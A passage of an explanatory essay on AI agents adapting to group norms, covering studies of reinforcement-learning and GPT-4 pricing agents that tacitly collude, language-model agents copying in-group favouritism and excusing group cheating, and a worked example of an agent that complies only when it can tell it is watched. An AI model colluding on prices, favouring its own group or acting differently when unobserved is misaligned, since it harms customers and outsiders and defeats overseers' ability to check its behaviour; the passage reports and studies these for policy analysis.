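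The hard part is recognising a new situation when it is less obvious than a burst pipe, such as a gradual change in what colleagues expect. LoSoNA suggests that language models may be weak at this, because the two that did best could infer most of the local norms after a hint but usually missed them without one. An agent that follows its old rules by default will look for changes even less often. Developers could have it check at set times, for example by reviewing the past month's reactions from colleagues, or whenever several people in a row break its current rule. Checking more often would catch changes sooner, but it would also make the agent more likely to see a change that isn't there.

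## When adapting to local norms is a mistake

An agent that adapts perfectly to a group's changing norms can still do harm, because some groups cooperate in ways that hurt outsiders. For example, sellers who all keep their prices high have solved a collective action problem. Each could earn more for a while by undercutting the rest, but they all do better if nobody does, and their customers pay more as a result.

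### Sellers that learned not to compete

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple reinforcement learners can reach such an arrangement by themselves. Two simulated sellers of similar products repeatedly set prices, using the prices both had charged in the previous period as input. Nobody instructed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

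The table applies the study's demand formula to 100 potential customers, with each item costing the seller 1 to supply.

| | Price | Profit per seller | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers compete | 1.47 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.93 | 33.7 | 73 |

If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, the first earns 41.2 and the second 20.0. The cut earns the first seller about 7.5 more than before, but a single period of competitive prices afterwards would more than cancel the gain, because each seller would then earn 11.4 less than before the cut. A seller that expects this response has good reason not to cut its price.

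Across a wide range of settings, the learners' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one learner to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price in response, and the price war usually ended within five to seven periods, when both returned to their old prices. The original cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight in the learners' decisions, most of the extra profit disappeared, which suggests that the threat of punishment had sustained it. Adding competitors reduced profits from 85% of the way to the monopoly level with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

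The prices also differed from run to run, and Anagnou and Salge use the study as an example of arbitrary, norm-like behaviour among machines. If a newcomer had undercut these sellers, faced a price war in response, worked out why and raised its price, it would have shown normative competence. It would also have joined a scheme that, at the full monopoly price, makes customers pay 31% more and leaves 21 in every 100 without the product.

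### How easily pricing agents fall into this pattern

Later research found that this result depends heavily on the algorithm and the market. Calvano's learners typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs of algorithms ended up with prices close to the competitive level, but two copies of an algorithm called UCB kept prices near the maximum.

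Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano's. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises the results. The agents charged more than the competitive price under both prompts tested, neither of which included an instruction to coordinate. Prices were higher when the prompt emphasised not undermining profitability than when it included a reminder that a lower price can increase sales. The agents often wrote in their plans about avoiding a price war. When the researchers inserted this concern into an agent's plan and reran the simulation from that point, the agent raised its price, so the written reasoning seems to have influenced its behaviour.

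Whether agents keep prices high also depends on the program around the model. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language-model agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary, and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they played against copies of themselves. Inspecting the model and its prompt would therefore not be enough to predict how it will behave in a market. Differences between sellers may also help customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that a seller with poorer access to market data can't reliably detect price cuts, so its threat to punish them is less credible.

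Some evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), which studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopted the software increased their margins only if they had local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it, as one would expect if the software weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, and they could not observe what it had learned.

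Garra also compared three remedies, using agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1, which were less inclined than GPT-4 to keep prices high. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but didn't remove the problem. Charging sellers for the expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect. Changing what a group's members gain from a harmful norm may therefore break it more easily than telling them not to follow it.

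### Learning to favour one's own group

Outsiders can also lose when a group simply shares among its own members. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen divided eight language-model agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate test decisions. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the outsider. She tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

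Favouritism depended on whether agents could keep points for themselves. When they could not, seeing the group names was enough to produce strong favouritism in 12 of the OpenAI models, with a median of about 6 points. The median fell to about 2 once agents could keep points, and what they had seen in earlier rounds then mattered more. That experience added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 models, and agents also favoured strangers who carried their group's name.

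Chen replaced the ten rounds with invented records to test whether the agents were attached to their group or copying its behaviour. The table shows the resulting favouritism in four models. Negative numbers mean the agent favoured the outsider.

| What the record showed | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favoured itself | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
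| Everyone split equally | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favoured the other | −5.0 | −8.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Each group favoured itself, but this member had been stingy and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −7.7 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so, which is hard to explain as loyalty. In the last row, an individual's reputation overrode the group's norm for eleven of the models, which sided with the generous outsider. The four smallest still favoured the stingy member.

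Testing an agent only in a fair group can fail to show that it will adopt an unfair norm. When the agents generated their own history, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions. It had started by sharing equally, so it only ever saw an equal norm. After seeing a record in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group too.

The agents could also adopt their group's attitude to wrongdoing, so an agent that learns from sanctions can learn whose wrongdoing to excuse. When a member of their own group cheated, most models would give up a point to publicly disavow the cheater. If the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 agents that disavowed the cheater fell by 56 to 81 percentage points.

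The points had no value outside the game, and rewording the prompt removed the effect of history in some small and mid-sized models. The evidence is stronger for the nine models that showed the effect under every wording.

### Knowing when nobody is watching

Even when a norm is good, an agent that predicts sanctions well won't necessarily follow it. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 6 points, and the group notices 40% of violations and fines the agent 20 points for each one it notices. An agent that can't tell when others are watching expects to lose 8 points in fines per violation, so it complies. An agent that can tell will comply when someone is watching and break the rule the other 60% of the time, but the group will see no violations from either agent.

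Greater normative competence has made this agent less trustworthy. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper therefore treats normative compliance as a separate goal. Testers would need an independent record of what the agent did, including when it had reason to think nobody would find out, because they can't measure compliance by counting sanctions.

### Whether AI agents should punish violators

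The same paper argues that agents should also help enforce norms, for example by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. Otherwise, people would have less reason to obey the law as AI agents replaced human customers and business partners.

A small example shows how few AI agents it could take for this to happen. A supplier can save 100 by ignoring a court order, but loses 20 for each customer who leaves as a result. It has ten customers, each with a 60% chance of leaving, so the expected loss is 120 and the supplier obeys. If AI agents that never leave for such reasons replace two of the customers, the expected loss falls to 96, and ignoring the order becomes profitable.

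One objection is that agents would punish the wrong people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suppliers are breaking the law. An agent correctly identifies 18 of them but wrongly suspects 5% of the other 980, or 49 suppliers. Almost three-quarters of the suppliers it punishes would be innocent. Human customers make mistakes too, but different customers tend to make different ones. If many buyers used agents based on the same model, an innocent supplier might lose all of them at once.

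Another objection is that agents lack the standing to punish. People who criticise a neighbour usually live under the same rules and can expect criticism in return. An AI agent is not a member of the community in this way, and its owner may not know that it has punished someone. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper partly agrees. It does not regard AI agents as citizens with political views of their own, and it opposes agents pressuring business partners over which party to support.

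Both objections are weaker when an agent acts on a public finding, such as a court judgment, instead of its own suspicions. The court has already decided both the facts and the rule, and the agent only adds to the consequences. Acting on such findings would preserve much of the deterrence in the example above. It would not help with informal norms, such as washing the cups, because courts don't rule on them. There, an agent could tell the people it works for what it has seen and leave the response to them.

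### Which norms should bind an agent

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for local and plural norms. They reject the assumption that reasonable people would eventually agree on one set of values if they had enough time and information. Since disagreement persists, they argue, AI developers should ask how people can live together despite it. They want communities to be able to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, and systems to keep adapting through feedback. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one that provides technical support, so a single standard would not suit both.

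Their proposal limits this freedom. Communities would have to respect the constraints of the wider society, the company that provides the underlying model would maintain basic safeguards, and several overlapping bodies would share authority. Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that although norms vary, researchers can rigorously study how societies manage conflict between them. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves much to the wider society. The sellers' price norm is local, stable and well enforced, but it harms customers, who have no say within the group and need a competition authority or a court to act for them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that groups' norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and they rely on institutions such as courts and legislatures to manage the conflict.

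Anagnou and Salge cite a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to align AI systems with the social, legal and moral norms appropriate to their roles, instead of with human preferences. In a contractualist version, these are the norms that the people affected could accept after reasoning with one another as equals. A pricing agent would then have obligations to buyers as well as to the seller that runs it, and buyers could reasonably reject a norm against price cuts. The same test would rule out a reputation system that lets a majority ignore a minority.

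The test is hard to apply. If a majority vote decides what people could accept, the majority can approve a rule that exploits everyone else, but if everyone has to agree, hardly any rule will pass. Someone also has to decide who counts as affected. The buyers clearly count, but a rival seller that goes bankrupt after a price cut is affected too.

Fixed limits avoid some of this bargaining by ruling out certain actions whatever a group wants. Many legal systems already do this. In the United States, for example, religious groups may shun members for dressing immodestly but may not physically abuse children, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper. Claude Opus 5.5's reluctance to copy favouritism shows that a model can partly resist a group's norm, although Chen's experiment does not show where the reluctance came from. Fixed limits work best for serious and easily recognised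 harms. They are less useful for pricing, where the same high price may result from collusion or a shortage.

These approaches can be combined. A group could decide its own manners, everyone affected could have a say in norms that also affect outsiders, and fixed limits could rule out the worst harms. The dispute would then be mostly about which approach should apply to which cases.

All of them face the objection that human norms are suited to human abilities. A shopkeeper who checks a rival's prices and matches them is behaving normally. In the pricing example, if the rival takes five periods to notice a price cut, the seller that made it gains about 37 in the meantime, enough to pay for three periods of price war. Software that matches prices instantly removes that gain, so sellers lose their reason to cut prices. Similarly, "first come, first served" is a fair way to share a tennis court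 until someone's agent checks for free slots every second. An agent that copies human behaviour faithfully can therefore defeat the purpose of a norm. It would need to consider what would happen if many equally fast agents did the same, and people may have to write new norms for cases the old ones don't cover.

### A body that rules on unclear cases

The Knight First Amendment Institute paper proposes that agents consult Model Specification Institutions. In each institution, a panel of citizens or experts would maintain a document of norms. The institution would also produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which developers could use to train their agents. If an agent asked about a case that neither the document nor the examples covered, a human jury might answer, or a model might predict the jury's decision, with regular checks against real verdicts.

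One of the paper's cases concerns an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer, with instructions to consider price, quality and reliability. The agent learns that a long-standing supplier may not have paid its taxes. In one version, many people on social media have made the accusation. In another, a lower court has found the supplier guilty. In a third, the supplier has only expressed political support for not paying taxes.

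Suppose the institution's document requires agents to support the courts, ignore rumours and respect free speech. The agent can then settle two versions of the case by itself, keeping the supplier that faces only online accusations and the one that has only expressed an opinion. The version with a court finding is harder because the supplier may still appeal. The agent first asks a state-run service whether the judgment is valid and whether an appeal is pending. If one is, the document doesn't clearly settle the case, so the agent sends it to the institution. A predictive model estimates that 55% of jurors would keep the supplier until the appeal is over. That is too close to rely on, so a human jury takes the case. Meanwhile, the agent renews the contract for one month, which keeps the shelves full without committing the retailer for a year.

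The ruling would also guide other retailers' agents, which solves the coordination problem that Hadfield and Weingast's buyers faced. But that wider reach makes a mistake much more harmful, because a supplier could lose most of its market over a wrong ruling, rather than the one customer it loses when a single retailer wrongly drops it.

Who controls the institution therefore matters a great deal. The paper argues that democratic procedures should determine how the institution's members are chosen, much as the law governs the selection of judges and juries, and that AI developers should not choose them. A trade association could run an institution that retailers could choose to join, covering matters that a community leaves to private choice. A city or state could run one for matters of law and require agents to follow its rulings.

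Even if the members are chosen fairly, whoever words the questions can influence the answers, and if the predictive model handles most cases, whoever trains it holds much of the power. A developer with no seat on the panel could regain its influence by supplying that model. A government could use a state-run institution to cut off its critics, which is close to the political pressure the paper wants agents to resist. Trade associations represent their members, not the suppliers or customers their rulings affect, so an association of sellers could use rulings on "responsible pricing" to openly coordinate the kind of above-competitive prices that Calvano's learners reached by trial and error.

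Three safeguards would reduce these risks: publishing the rulings, letting affected outsiders appeal, and regularly testing the predictions against independently chosen juries. But an agent may make thousands of decisions before an appeal is over, and a supplier that wins its appeal would still need its former customers to be willing to buy from it again.
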